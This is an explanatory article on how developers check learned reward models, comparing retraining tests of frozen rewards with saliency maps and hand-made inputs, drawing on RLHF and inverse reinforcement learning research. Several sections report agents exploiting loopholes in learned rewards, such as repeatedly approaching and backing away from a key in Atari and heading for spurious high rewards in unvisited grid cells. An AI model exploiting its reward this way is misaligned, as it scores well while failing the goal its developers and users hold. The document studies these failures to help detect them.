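# Checking a learned reward: watching the policy it trains or inspecting the reward itself

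## Learned rewards and the two ways of checking them

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, the agent, by letting it act and giving its behavior a numerical score, which is computed by a reward function. A programmer can write the reward function for an Atari game because the game already keeps score, but nobody knows how to write one for most tasks outside games. Developers instead fit a model to human judgments or demonstrations, and use it to score behavior in place of a person. This model is called a learned reward function, or reward model. Developers train chatbots and robots on these scores, so a mistake in the reward model can become a mistake in what the finished system does. The two main ways to look for such mistakes are to train an agent on the reward and watch how it behaves, and to examine the reward function itself.

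### Fitting a reward to comparisons

The usual case for learning a reward comes from *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017). Nobody knows how to express "clean the table" or "scramble an egg" as a function of a robot's sensors, and a simple rule that roughly captures the goal often leads to behavior that scores well but isn't what anyone wanted. Demonstrations help where people can perform the task, but people cannot easily demonstrate movements for a robot with many joints and a non-human body. They can still recognize the right behavior when they see it. Because training can take thousands of hours of experience, too much for people to score, the team collected a small number of judgments, fitted a model to them and used it to score the rest. About an hour of human feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

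The judgments were comparisons. A person watched two clips, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better one. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952, connects such choices to scores. If the reward model gives the clips total scores r₁ and r₂, the predicted probability that a person prefers the first is

P(1 over 2) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂))).

Suppose the scores are 2 and 1, a difference of 1. The formula then gives a probability of 0.73 that the person picks the first clip. The loss is −log 0.73, about 0.31, if the person picked the first clip, and −log 0.27, about 1.31, if they picked the second. Fitting adjusts the model to minimize the total loss over all comparisons. Christiano and colleagues compare the fitted scores to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings gives the odds of a win.

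The same formula applies to language models, with two answers to one prompt in place of two clips. Lambert (2025) points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that only the difference between scores matters, so scores of 102 and 101 also give 0.73. A single score therefore means little without another to compare it with.

### A reward that fits its data for the wrong reason

A reward model can agree with its data and still be wrong. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a similar error in a neural network that learns to drive by copying a human. If the camera image includes the dashboard, the network can learn to brake when the brake indicator is lit, because the light is on whenever the driver brakes in the recordings. The network treats this effect of braking as its cause, so it drives badly even though it matches the recordings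 closely. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (Michaud, Gleave and Russell, 2020) applies the example to a learned reward, with an agent that observes human drivers and learns to give positive reward to braking when the indicator is on.

In a simplified version, a drive has ten steps, and a pedestrian is in the road at two of them. The true reward is +1 for braking with a pedestrian ahead, −1 for braking on an empty road and 0 otherwise. The learned reward is +1 for braking with the light on, whatever is in the road, and 0 otherwise. A careful human driver brakes only at the two steps with a pedestrian, and the two rewards agree at every step of that drive, so even a thousand more careful drives would not distinguish them.

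The standard vocabulary of reinforcement learning makes the cost of this mistake precise. A state s is the situation at one step, here the road and the dashboard. An action a is what the agent does, such as pressing the brake, and s′ is the state that follows. The reward R(s,a,s′) scores that one transition. A policy π is the agent's rule for choosing actions, usually as probabilities: in state s, brake with probability 0.9. The return of a run is its total reward,

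G = R(s₀,a₀,s₁) + γR(s₁,a₁,s₂) + γ²R(s₂,a₂,s₃) + …,

where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. For a language model the picture is usually simpler: the prompt is the state, the whole answer is the action, and there is no discounting. An optimal policy is one with the highest expected return.

*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) uses "regret" to mean the true return lost by following a policy that is optimal for the learned reward instead of one that is optimal for the true reward. In the ten-step drive, with γ = 1, the best policy for the true reward brakes at the two pedestrians and earns 2. The best policy for the learned reward brakes at every step, since pressing the pedal always turns on the light. It earns a learned return of 10 but a true return of 2 − 8 = −6, so the regret is 2 − (−6) = 8.

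### Differences that do not matter

Some changes to a reward cause no regret at all. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified the most important kind, potential shaping. Choose any function Φ that assigns a number, the potential, to each state, and set

R′(s,a,s′) = R(s,a,s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The extra terms nearly all cancel over a run. For T steps they add up to

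[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)] + … + [γᵀΦ(s_T) − γᵀ⁻¹Φ(s_{T−1})] = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

If γ is below 1 and the potential is bounded, the first term on the right shrinks to zero as the run goes on, leaving −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the starting state. Every policy's return from that state shifts by the same amount, so the best policy does not change.

Klassen (2016), in lecture slides titled *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, shows why the subtraction is essential with the example of a bicycle on a short row of positions. Each move loses 1 point and reaching the goal earns 100. A designer who wants faster learning adds 3 points for every move toward the goal. A move forward now earns 2 points and a move back still loses 1, so riding back and forth forever earns more than arriving. The potential-based version also subtracts 3 points for every move away from the goal.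 A round trip then loses 2 points, as it did before the bonus was added, and the goal is again worth reaching. In 1998 Randløv and Alstrøm reported this failure in practice, with a simulated bicycle that rode in circles because they rewarded it for heading toward the goal and did not penalize it for heading away.

Multiplying a reward by a positive constant also leaves the optimal policies unchanged. Two reward functions are equivalent if they differ only by such rescaling and potential shaping, and equivalent rewards have the same optimal policies in every environment with the same states, actions and discount factor. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any other transformation can make a policy that was suboptimal under the original reward optimal under the new one, unless one assumes more about the environment.

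This makes the brake light example harder to judge. Suppose we add shaping to the true driving reward, with Φ = 5 when the light is on and 0 when it is off. Ignoring discounting, the reward is 5 higher at the step when the light comes on and 5 lower at the step when it goes out, so the changes cancel over any drive that begins and ends with the light off. Someone who noticed the jump would be right that the reward is sensitive to the light, but wrong to call that a fault.

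In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) show how much of a reward can be determined from unlimited comparisons by people whose errors follow the Bradley-Terry pattern. If people compare complete runs, the data determine the reward only up to a form of potential shaping and the reward of any transition that no run can reach. If people compare fragments of every length, only the rewards of impossible transitions remain undetermined. In a car with a working bulb, pressing the brake without lighting the indicator is impossible, so no amount of data from that car can determine the reward for it, and this starts to matter once the bulb fails. Braking on an empty road is possible, so comparisons that included it would expose the faulty reward, but careful drivers never supplied any.

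### Training with a penalty

Developers of language models, and increasingly of robots, start from a policy that already works fairly well and use the learned reward to improve it. They usually add a penalty for moving away from this starting policy, written π₀. Training then seeks the policy π that maximizes

E[r(τ)] − β·KL(π‖π₀).

Here τ is one rollout (a recorded run, such as a drive or an answer), r(τ) is its score under the learned reward, and E is the average over rollouts of π. The Kullback-Leibler divergence KL(π‖π₀) is the average of log(π(τ)/π₀(τ)) over the same rollouts. It is zero when the two policies behave identically and grows as π makes rollouts common that were rare under π₀. The number β sets the strength of the penalty on this divergence, so a larger β keeps the policy closer to its starting point even when moving away would increase reward. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022)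 observe in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that without the penalty, the ideal language model would put all its probability on the highest-scoring text.

With the penalty, the best policy has a closed form:

π(τ) = π₀(τ)·exp(r(τ)/β) / Z, or π(τ) ∝ π₀(τ)·exp(r(τ)/β).

Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. If we call the right-hand side π*, the objective can be rewritten as β·log Z − β·KL(π‖π*). The first term does not depend on π, and the second reaches its maximum of zero when π equals π*, so π* is the solution.

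Training reweights the rollouts that the starting policy already produces by the exponential of their score divided by β. Suppose the starting policy brakes needlessly in 10% of its drives, and the brake-light reward scores those drives 2 points above the others. With β = 1, their weight grows by a factor of e², about 7.4, and their share rises from 10% to 45%. With β = 4, their share rises only to about 15%. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) apply the same formula to robots whose reward model scores camera images against an instruction. They treat it as a first approximation when training adjusts the whole policy, since such training also creates behavior that the starting policy never showed.

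### Watching the policy, or examining the reward

In a rollout test, developers train a policy on the learned reward and judge the reward by what the policy does. Gleave and colleagues call this the rollout method and trace it back to the earliest work on inferring rewards from demonstrations. For the brake-light reward, a developer would train the driving policy, run it in a simulator, and see in the recorded drives that the car brakes on an empty road. The observer doesn't need to inspect the reward function or already suspect a problem with the dashboard, because any passenger would complain about such braking. However, the test requires a full training run, and the recording shows that something is wrong without identifying the light as the cause.

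Direct inspection does not require training a policy. The developer gives the reward function two inputs with the same road and the same pressed pedal, one with the light on and one with it off, and compares the scores. De Haan and colleagues describe the same kind of intervention on a human driver, whose braking does not change when someone sets the light by hand. Other tools include saliency maps, which mark the parts of an image that most affect the score, and measures of distance between two reward functions. Michaud and colleagues suggest that the reward may be easier to interpret than the policy, because a capable agent's goal may be simpler than its means of reaching it. For example, a visitor riding to the airport with a friend through an unfamiliar city can predict the destination but not the turns. This is more a conjecture about future systems than a finding. A practical weakness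 of inspection is that somebody must think to check the light or have a tool that draws attention to it.

*Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration* (Sanneman and Shah, 2021) draws the same distinction, between "policy space" explanations, which demonstrate behavior, and "feature space" explanations, which list what the reward depends on and how heavily. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) gives some evidence of how well people diagnose a reward from behavior. In a small experiment, twelve people corrected a robot arm whose demonstrations had neglected one feature of a mug-carrying task, such as distance from a laptop. People who first watched the robot act on its learned reward often misidentified the neglected feature. People who were told which feature it was mostly concentrated on it, and only their demonstrations improved the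 reward on average. Much of that gain came from the extra weight the researchers could give to demonstrations aimed at a known feature. When every condition used the same weighting, the differences were no longer significant. The explanation was also correct by design, so the study does not test whether inspection would have found the feature.

### Reward, training and behavior

When the test car brakes for no reason, the developer has to establish separately whether the reward is right, whether training optimized it well, and whether the resulting behavior is acceptable. A reward is right if it is equivalent to the true one, or close enough that its optimal policies lose little true return. This depends only on the reward function, so it is settled before any policy exists.

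Training can fail even when the reward is right. Korbak and colleagues distinguish choosing the wrong target from failing to come close to the chosen one. A car trained too briefly on a perfect reward may also brake at odd moments. Michaud and colleagues' main complaint about rollouts is that a failed run often leaves it unclear whether the reward or the training went wrong. Conversely, with the brake-light reward and β = 4, the car drives much as it did before training, so a developer could credit the reward with good behavior that came from the starting policy.

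Which behavior is acceptable is up to the people who will live with the system, and their judgment depends on what they measure. Luo and colleagues used a learned reward to train a simulated robot to open the middle one of several drawers. After training, the robot succeeded more often, but it also opened the wrong drawer more often. A developer who tracked only the success rate would have approved the trained robot.

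## Judging a reward by the policy it trains

Developers usually want a reward function only to train a policy that behaves well, and the case for the rollout test starts from that goal. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out that a good policy often does not require a perfectly accurate reward model. High accuracy also does not guarantee a good policy. For language models, accuracy usually means the share of answer pairs that the reward model ranks as people did, and *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) cites three earlier studies in which more accurate reward models did not necessarily train stronger language models. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes a full training run followed by tests of the finished model as the gold standard for judging a reward model, but too expensive for routine use.

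Training a policy is also a way to search for faults in the reward. A reinforcement learning algorithm tries many behaviors and makes the high-scoring ones more common, so if the reward model gives a high score to a behavior its designers never imagined, training may well find it. The observer doesn't need to understand how the reward model computes its scores, and the procedure is the same for a small table of rewards and a network with billions of parameters.

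Judging a reward by the policy it trains also ignores harmless differences between rewards. In the ten-step drive, consider two candidates, one that doubles every true reward and the brake-light reward. A policy that is optimal for the doubled reward has a regret of 0, compared with 8 for one that is optimal for the brake-light reward. Comparing reward values on the careful driver's recording would instead favor the brake-light reward, which matches the true reward exactly there, while the doubled reward is off by 1 at each of the two pedestrians.

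Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, reject direct comparison of rewards on similar grounds, and add that two rewards can agree almost everywhere and still produce very different behavior. They think counting the situations where two policies act differently is not enough, since one wrong action can ruin a task. They recommend comparing values instead. The value V_π(s) is the expected true return of policy π from state s. Their "inverse learning error" is the size of the difference between V for the expert's policy and V for the policy that is optimal under the learned reward. If the expert is optimal, this is regret measured from every state. It is zero when both policies are equally good, even if they act differently. Computing it requires the true reward, so researchers mostly use such measures in games and simulators, where they know the true reward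 and can hide it from the learner.

### The reward as a means to a policy

Judging a reward by the policy it trains comes from inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from demonstrations. In *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) found that an observed policy is usually optimal under a large set of reward functions, including one that is zero everywhere, which makes every policy equally good. Demonstrations alone therefore could not identify the right reward, so it was natural to check whether the learned reward produced good behavior instead.

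Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this into a guarantee. They assumed that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, R(s) = w·φ(s). For a driver, φ(s) might record whether the car has just hit something and whether it is in the middle lane, while w holds the unknown weights. The expected return of a policy is then w·μ(π), where

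μ(π) = E[φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) + …]

is the expected discounted total of each feature. If w has length at most 1, then for the expert's policy π_E

|w·μ(π) − w·μ(π_E)| ≤ ‖μ(π) − μ(π_E)‖.

A policy whose feature totals lie within ε of the expert's therefore has a true return at most ε below the expert's, whatever the true weights are. To find such a policy, the algorithm picks the weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin, trains a new policy on those weights, and repeats until the margin is no more than ε. The designer can then test the resulting policies and keep one that performs acceptably. Abbeel and Ng state that the algorithm may never recover the true reward. It uses each guessed reward only to train the next policy.

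Christiano and colleagues learned the reward from human comparisons instead of demonstrations, but they also judged it by the agent it trained. In their method, the agent acts and trains on the current reward model while people compare clips of its recent behavior and the reward model trains on all the comparisons so far. On tasks with a known reward, they measured the agent's true return. With 700 comparisons, the agent nearly matched agents trained on the true reward in all eight simulated robotics tasks. For new behaviors such as a backflip, they described the goal in words and judged videos of the agent.

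Christiano and colleagues also tried collecting all the comparisons at the start of training, before the agent had learned much, and this worked badly. In Pong, it sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but didn't try to score, and repeated the same volley over and over. The reward model had captured only part of the true reward, and nobody was comparing the later behavior that would have exposed the missing part. They concluded that people should keep giving feedback throughout training. The result also raises a doubt about the finished reward model, because in a normal run people correct it throughout training.

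### Freezing the reward and starting again

In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) trained agents on nine Atari games, using expert demonstrations and up to 6,800 comparisons per run. In most runs a program supplied the comparisons, always choosing the clip with the higher game score. To test the finished reward, they took the reward model from the most successful run for each game, stopped updating it, and trained another agent on it from scratch.

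In its fullest form, the retraining test has five steps:

1. Learn the reward in the usual way, with an original agent whose behavior people compare.
2. Freeze the reward model, so that its parameters no longer change and nobody labels any more behavior.
3. Start a new policy with random parameters, and train it on the frozen reward alone.
4. Record the new policy's rollouts and score them by the true reward, or have people judge them if there is no true reward to use.
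5. Repeat with several random seeds, and compare the new policies with the original agent.

It also helps to plot the learned and true returns as the new policy trains. If the learned return rises while the true return falls, the policy is exploiting the learned reward.

Ibarz and colleagues found no game in which a new agent trained with a finished reward model did significantly better than the original agent, even though having the finished model from the start should make the game easier to learn. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new agent did much worse. Graphs of single training runs in three games show the learned return rising as the game score collapses, because the agents had found loopholes in the reward. The researchers suggest that timing was part of the problem. The learned rewards followed the game score well over long stretches of play but less precisely over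 short ones, and in some games an agent can exploit a badly timed reward. For example, if a reward model rewards an agent just before it touches a key, the agent could collect that reward repeatedly by approaching the key and backing away.

The original agents had also found loopholes. When one began to exploit a fault, its new behavior soon appeared among the clips for comparison, and the next update of the reward model removed the fault. Ibarz and colleagues saw persistent exploitation only with frozen rewards, and took this as evidence for keeping a person in the loop, which is reasonable advice for training a good Atari player. But because of these updates, the original agent had trained on a long series of reward models, r₁, r₂, …, rₙ, while the new agent had only rₙ. The original agent's success therefore depended on the comparisons used to update each model in the series.

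### Better original agents, worse new ones

Ibarz and colleagues gave this experiment about half a page. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) devoted a whole paper to it, *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*. They call a new agent's poor performance on a frozen reward a "relearning failure", and they investigated what makes such failures more or less severe.

Their main experiment uses HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged robot whose true reward combines forward speed with a penalty for large movements. A program generated the preferences by sampling from the Bradley-Terry model under the true reward. Every run of reward learning used 2,000 comparisons of 50-step segments, spread over 50 rounds. The researchers varied only the sampling budget, which is the total number of steps the original agent trained for while the reward model was learning. It ranged from 1 million to 8 million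 steps, which gave the agent 20,000 to 160,000 steps of training between rounds of comparisons.

They ran reward learning ten times at each budget, then froze each learned reward and trained five new agents on it, for 50 new agents per budget. The new agents used the same learning algorithm and settings as the original agent. As the budget grew, the original agents earned higher true returns but the new agents earned lower ones. Someone who watched only the original agents would have picked the largest budget, which produced the worst rewards for training new agents.

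McKinney and colleagues looked for an explanation in the comparisons. In an example dataset from a run with 8 million steps, the segments clustered at high true reward, because training between rounds had already made the agent good at running. A dataset from a run with 1 million steps covered poor, middling and good running more evenly. They suggest that the reward model in the first case had fitted the differences among good runs but had little data on the region between bad and good. A new agent has to cross that region because it starts with random movements. This remains a hypothesis, since they did not rebalance a large-budget dataset to see whether the new agents recovered.

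The HalfCheetah result also does not show what was wrong with the rewards. True returns could be low because a reward's optimal policy is bad, or because the reward has the right optimal policy but guides an untrained policy poorly toward it. Either is a problem for a developer who wants to reuse the reward, but the reward is misspecified only in the first case.

In a 10-by-10 gridworld where the agent earns 10 for reaching one corner, however, longer sampling did not noticeably harm new agents. After about 400,000 steps, the learned reward still moved further from the true one as measured by EPIC, a distance measure that ignores rescaling and potential shaping. Retraining in the same grid cannot show whether this extra distance was harmless or would have mattered in another environment. McKinney and colleagues think the small grid may leave little room for gradual decline, because the original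 agent either finds the best policy for each version of the reward or explores so little that reward learning fails altogether.

### High rewards in rooms nobody visits

A second gridworld shows more clearly how a frozen reward fails. A wall with a gap two cells wide divides the 20 by 20 grid into an inside half and an outside half, and the agent earns reward for staying inside. McKinney and colleagues ran reward learning with 20 random seeds. For each frozen reward, they computed a near-optimal policy directly instead of training a new agent by trial and error, so poor agent training cannot explain a bad result.

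With a single reward network, some new policies did substantially better than the original agents, but almost as many did substantially worse, with returns close to zero. With an ensemble of five networks, every new policy did at least as well as its original agent. The original agents performed about equally well in both cases, so watching them would not have shown that the ensemble made a difference.

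The failures came from the outside half. The original agents mostly stayed inside, so the data contained few comparisons involving outside cells, and the network's outputs there were largely arbitrary. Some were very high, and McKinney and colleagues call these "reward delusions". An original agent that seldom goes outside may never encounter one, but a policy trained from scratch on the frozen reward will head for the highest reward it can reach. If a spurious reward outside is higher than anything inside, the new policy goes out through the gap and stays outside.

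Averaging lowers such peaks. Each network in the ensemble trains on its own random resample of the comparisons, and the final reward is the mean of their normalized outputs. Suppose all five networks score the best inside cell at 10 and score some unvisited outside cell at 14, 6, 4, 3 and −2. A policy optimized on the first network alone would go to the outside cell. The mean for that cell is 5, so a policy optimized on the ensemble stays inside. If the errors are independent and equally large, averaging five networks reduces their standard deviation by a factor of √5, about 2.2. Averaging does not reduce an error that all five networks share, such as one caused by a brake light that was lit in every recording of braking.

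These experiments are small, and both environments are simple. The true reward in HalfCheetah is nearly linear in what the robot observes, and no humans supplied preferences. McKinney and colleagues say they do not know whether the Atari failures have the same cause, or whether ensembles and shorter sampling would help at larger scale. Their results still show that the original agent's good behavior can be poor evidence about the learned reward.

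### Which version tests the reward

Watching the original agent is the right check for a developer who plans to deploy that agent. McKinney and colleagues accept this, and say that such a developer can throw the reward away. They argue that the method should then count as a way of learning a policy from preferences, with the reward model as an aid to training. A developer needs the reward itself to be sound if they will use it with a different network, a stronger learning algorithm or another environment. Only freezing the reward and training a new policy on it tests that. Only this procedure should be called a rollout test of the reward, and most published results on agents trained alongside their rewards do not qualify.

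Retraining tests remain uncommon, but Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) ran one that responds directly to McKinney and colleagues. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, they used comparisons to learn a correction to a hand-written reward, then trained new policies from different seeds on the repaired reward. The new policies were close to optimal in simulations of traffic control, pandemic policy and glucose monitoring. When the researchers trained for longer than they had during the repair, performance improved further in the pandemic simulation, but in glucose monitoring it got worse after much longer training. They advise training new policies for the same number of steps as in the repair. This is sensible for anyone using the reward, but it makes the test too lenient, since the glucose reward probably still contains a fault that affects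 policies only late in training.

Continuing to update the reward, as Ibarz and colleagues advise, can close a loophole only if the new labels reflect what the designers want. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) includes a comparison that freezes the reward model after an initial phase while the policy keeps training. The available signal was faulty, and a reward model that kept learning from it would have learned to reward the exploit. Freezing was enough where the model had already captured the true reward, but in a gridworld called Absent Supervisor it had not, and the policy exploited the reward and collapsed.

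### Changing the environment or the starting policy

A stricter form of retraining in inverse reinforcement learning changes the environment as well as the agent. The review *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a well-known 2018 example with a simulated four-legged ant. After researchers disabled two of its legs, a policy learned by imitation failed completely, but an agent trained on a learned reward developed a new crawling gait. No demonstration had shown that gait, so the reward must have captured something about the goal separate from the original way of walking.

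A test in the original environment can miss faults in a reward that appear when the environment changes. *Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared several methods in RecSim, a simulator of recommendation systems. The experimenters increasingly withheld the genre that each task favored, which pushed the best policy into situations that the original data rarely covered. They computed the new policies exactly, so that errors in planning would not be mistaken for errors in the reward. With no change to the environment, IQ-Learn was competitive with the best method, LowRank. But for every additional 10 percentage points of time spent outside the original data, IQ-Learn's normalized return fell by about 17 points, while LowRank's did not change significantly.

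A poor result in a new environment is harder to interpret when exact planning is impossible. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates the error due to the learned reward from the error due to limited data about the new environment. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) chooses demonstrations with transfer in mind. It collects them under several different dynamics, or rules for how actions change the state, and selects the dynamics that most reduce uncertainty about the reward. This considerably reduced the number of demonstrations needed.

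The result also depends on the starting policy. *DrS* (2024), which learns reusable rewards for tasks with several stages, judges them mainly by training agents from scratch, which it describes as the most common and natural use of a reward. It also reports an experiment that adapted the policy left over from reward learning to new tasks, where the learned reward did slightly better than a hand-written one. That is good evidence for using the reward this way, but a policy that can already do most of the task may never reach the states where an untrained policy would go wrong, so the experiment may not test the reward there.

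Developers of language models nearly always start from a trained policy, because a network with random parameters would produce only gibberish for the reward model to score. Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, note that these developers often collect their comparisons, fit the reward model and train the policy one after the other. Training in this order uses a frozen reward, so it is closer to a retraining test than the joint training of an Atari agent is. However, it tests the reward with only one starting policy, and usually with a penalty for moving far from that policy. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark that covers more than 100 reward models, found that results can get significantly worse if the reward model and the policy come from different families of language models. A developer who uses a reward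 model with a new starting policy therefore has to run the test again.

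## Reading the reward network with saliency maps and hand-made inputs

Every new starting policy or environment requires another training run, so developers would like to find faults in a reward without training a policy. They usually cannot use distance measures such as EPIC, which need the true reward to compare against. Michaud and colleagues instead tried reading the reward network itself, using tools others had developed for image classifiers and policies. They knew of no earlier work applying these tools to reward functions. The closest was a 2019 method by Russell and Santos, which fits a simpler model to the reward and explains that model instead. The simpler model may not reproduce an important fault in the reward.

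### Why a reward might be easier to read than a policy

A goal can be simpler than the means of reaching it, as with the visitor who can predict the ride to the airport but not the turns. Michaud and colleagues expect this difference to grow as agents improve, because policies could become much more complex while the complexity of human goals stays constant or grows slowly. They still expect human goals to be too complicated to write down by hand. In chess, "checkmate the opponent" describes the goal of both a beginner and the strongest program, but even a grandmaster may not understand why the program moved a particular pawn. If other tasks are like chess, working out an agent's goal by watching it will become harder, while reading its reward will stay about as hard as it is now.

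Kalra and Brown (2023) write in *Can Differentiable Decision Trees Enable Interpretable Reward Learning from Human Feedback?* that understanding a reward can help predict how an agent would act with a different body or under different physical rules. A policy, by contrast, is specific to the setting it was trained in.

The argument concerns goals, but a developer has to read a network, and a simple goal doesn't guarantee a simple network. A network can also produce the right scores by a rule that nobody intended. Reward models for language can have billions of parameters, like the policies they train. The case for inspection therefore depends on whether the available tools can recover the rule a network follows.

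### From a map to a test

Michaud and colleagues used three tools. The first is gradient saliency. For one transition, they compute the derivative of the reward with respect to each input,

∂R/∂xᵢ,

where xᵢ might be the brightness of one pixel. The derivative measures how fast the reward changes when that input changes slightly. If R = 3x₁ − 0.1x₂, the derivatives are 3 and −0.1, so a map of their sizes marks the first input 30 times as strongly as the second. A gradient describes only small changes around the current input. If a network's output stays at 1 until an object has moved several squares, the gradient for that object can be zero even though its position decides the reward.

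An occlusion map shows the effect of larger changes. A program blurs each region of the image separately, scores the image again each time and plots the changes in reward as a heat map. The blur removes information about exactly where an object is or, if the input is a stack of frames, how it is moving. Occlusion maps work better than gradients for large images, where an object covers many pixels and no single pixel matters much. Michaud and colleagues also tried integrated gradients, Guided Grad-CAM, DeepLift and Shapley values, but these performed poorly on their reward functions.

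Michaud and colleagues' third tool is the counterfactual input, a hand-made transition that may never occur in the environment. If a saliency map suggests that the reward depends on an object, the researcher can remove, move, or duplicate it and check whether the reward changes as expected. Making these inputs takes time, so they use the maps to form hypotheses and the hand-made inputs to test them.

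The training data can also suggest hypotheses. Merker and colleagues measured how much each feature varied across the demonstrations for their robot arm, because people keep a feature within a narrow range when they pay attention to it. A feature that varies more than expected is worth checking, although the demonstrator may not have cared about it.

Researchers often don't test their interpretations of saliency maps by experiment. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, collected 46 claims about Atari agents from 11 papers that used saliency maps as evidence. Only three came with any further experimental evidence. Atrey and colleagues then tested some hypotheses of their own by changing the state of the game. In Amidar, a game like Pac-Man, the displayed score was often as salient as the player's character. They froze the score, counted it down from 3,000, or replaced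 it at intervals with zero or a random number. The agent's performance fell by different amounts, but the score's saliency followed almost the same pattern over time in each case, so nobody could have told from the maps alone which change hurt performance most.

Atrey and colleagues studied policies, but Michaud and colleagues apply the same kinds of gradients and blurs to rewards. In a recent parallel from language reward models, Nadaf (2026) found in *reward-lens* that a network component's calculated contribution to the score did not predict how much the score changed when he replaced that component's activity. The average rank correlations were −0.26 and −0.03 in the two models he examined.

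### A reward for hiding the goal

The clearest example of the method comes from CoinFlipGoal, an 11 by 11 gridworld. At the start of each episode, the goal block appears at random in the top left or the bottom right. The agent earns a reward of 1 when it covers the goal and 0 otherwise. Michaud and colleagues fitted a network R(s,s′) directly to the true reward on transitions from an expert's rollouts. This is much easier than learning from noisy human judgments, so one would expect the learned reward to be accurate.

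The program that runs the environment outputs 1 if the agent in s′ covers a goal block that was visible in s, and 0 otherwise. A network following this rule would need both pictures to find the goal in s and the agent in s′. However, the gradients were large for the pixels of s′ and very small for those of s. Michaud and colleagues guessed that the network had instead learned to output 0 if a goal block is visible anywhere in s′ and 1 otherwise, which requires only the second picture.

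In CoinFlipGoal the two rules always agree. There is one goal block, and the agent hides it by standing on it, so the goal disappears from the picture exactly when the agent reaches it. No amount of additional data from this environment could have separated the rules. Michaud and colleagues therefore made three transitions by hand that the environment would never produce:

| Hand-made transition | True reward | Learned reward |
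|---|---|---|
| No goal block anywhere | 0 | close to 1 |
| Two goal blocks, with the agent reaching one | 1 | close to 0 |
| Many goal blocks, with the agent reaching one | 1 | a large negative number |

The first two results match the guess. The third differs slightly. The guessed rule gives 0 whenever any goal is visible, but the network's score apparently falls as more goal blocks appear, so it is closer to a penalty for visible goals than to a yes-or-no rule.

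A developer who saw these results would probably reject the learned reward, since it rewards the agent for a grid with no goal in it. Michaud and colleagues then trained policies on it in CoinFlipGoal and in a new environment, TwoGoals, which always has a goal block in both corners. In TwoGoals, the learned reward was about 0 when the agent reached a goal, where the true reward is 1, and slightly less than 0 the rest of the time. Even so, in both environments, policies trained on the learned reward earned almost the same true return as policies trained on the true reward.

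### The score display in Seaquest

Michaud and colleagues repeated the exercise with two Atari games, Breakout and Seaquest. The reward networks received the last four frames of the game in grayscale, and again learned from the true reward, which was 1 whenever the player scored and 0 otherwise. In Breakout, occlusion maps showed that the reward depended mostly on the position of the ball, which makes sense because the player scores when the ball hits and destroys a brick. In Seaquest, the most consistently salient region was the score display.

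The difference comes from when each game updates its displayed score. Seaquest updates it in the same frame as the reward, so a network can predict the reward by detecting a change in those pixels, without reading the digits. Breakout updates it one step later, too late to help predict the reward. Michaud and colleagues recommend removing the score from the screen in such experiments. Christiano and colleagues had already blacked it out in all seven of their Atari games, along with the enemy ship count in BeamRider and the speedometer in Enduro.

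To test the maps, Michaud and colleagues removed the score display and ran the same reward networks again. The Breakout reward's outputs did not change and the Seaquest reward's became much noisier, so the maps had correctly indicated which reward the change would affect.

They then trained policies for 10 million steps on each learned reward and on the true reward, with and without the score display. The returns below are true returns, and the last column divides the fourth by the third:

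| Game | Score display | Trained on true reward | Trained on learned reward | Share of true-reward result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | shown | 360.3 | 141.9 | 39% |
| Breakout | removed | 258.5 | 90.1 | 35% |
| Seaquest | shown | 1,746 | 712 | 41% |
| Seaquest | removed | 934 | 540 | 58% |

Removing the score reduced the return from the learned reward by 37% in Breakout and 24% in Seaquest. Based on the maps, a developer would have trusted the Breakout reward and expected the Seaquest reward to fail without the score. Compared with training on the true reward in the same version of the game, the Seaquest reward did best when the score, its main feature, was removed.

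These figures are too rough to show that the Seaquest reward was better. Michaud and colleagues report a single return for each combination, with no range across random seeds, and shares from two different games are only loosely comparable. Policies trained on the true reward also did worse without the display, so the learned reward was not the only cause of the drop. Still, nothing in the table suggests that the saliency maps identified the better reward for training.

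The Breakout result also shows that a reward can look sound on inspection and still train poor policies. The learned reward depended on a sensible feature and output 0 and 1 at the right times, yet policies trained on it earned only 35% to 39% as much as those trained on the true reward. The network had learned from expert play, but a new agent starts by playing badly, which may have taken it into situations where the reward was inaccurate. Michaud and colleagues did not test this explanation.

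### Why inspection raises false alarms

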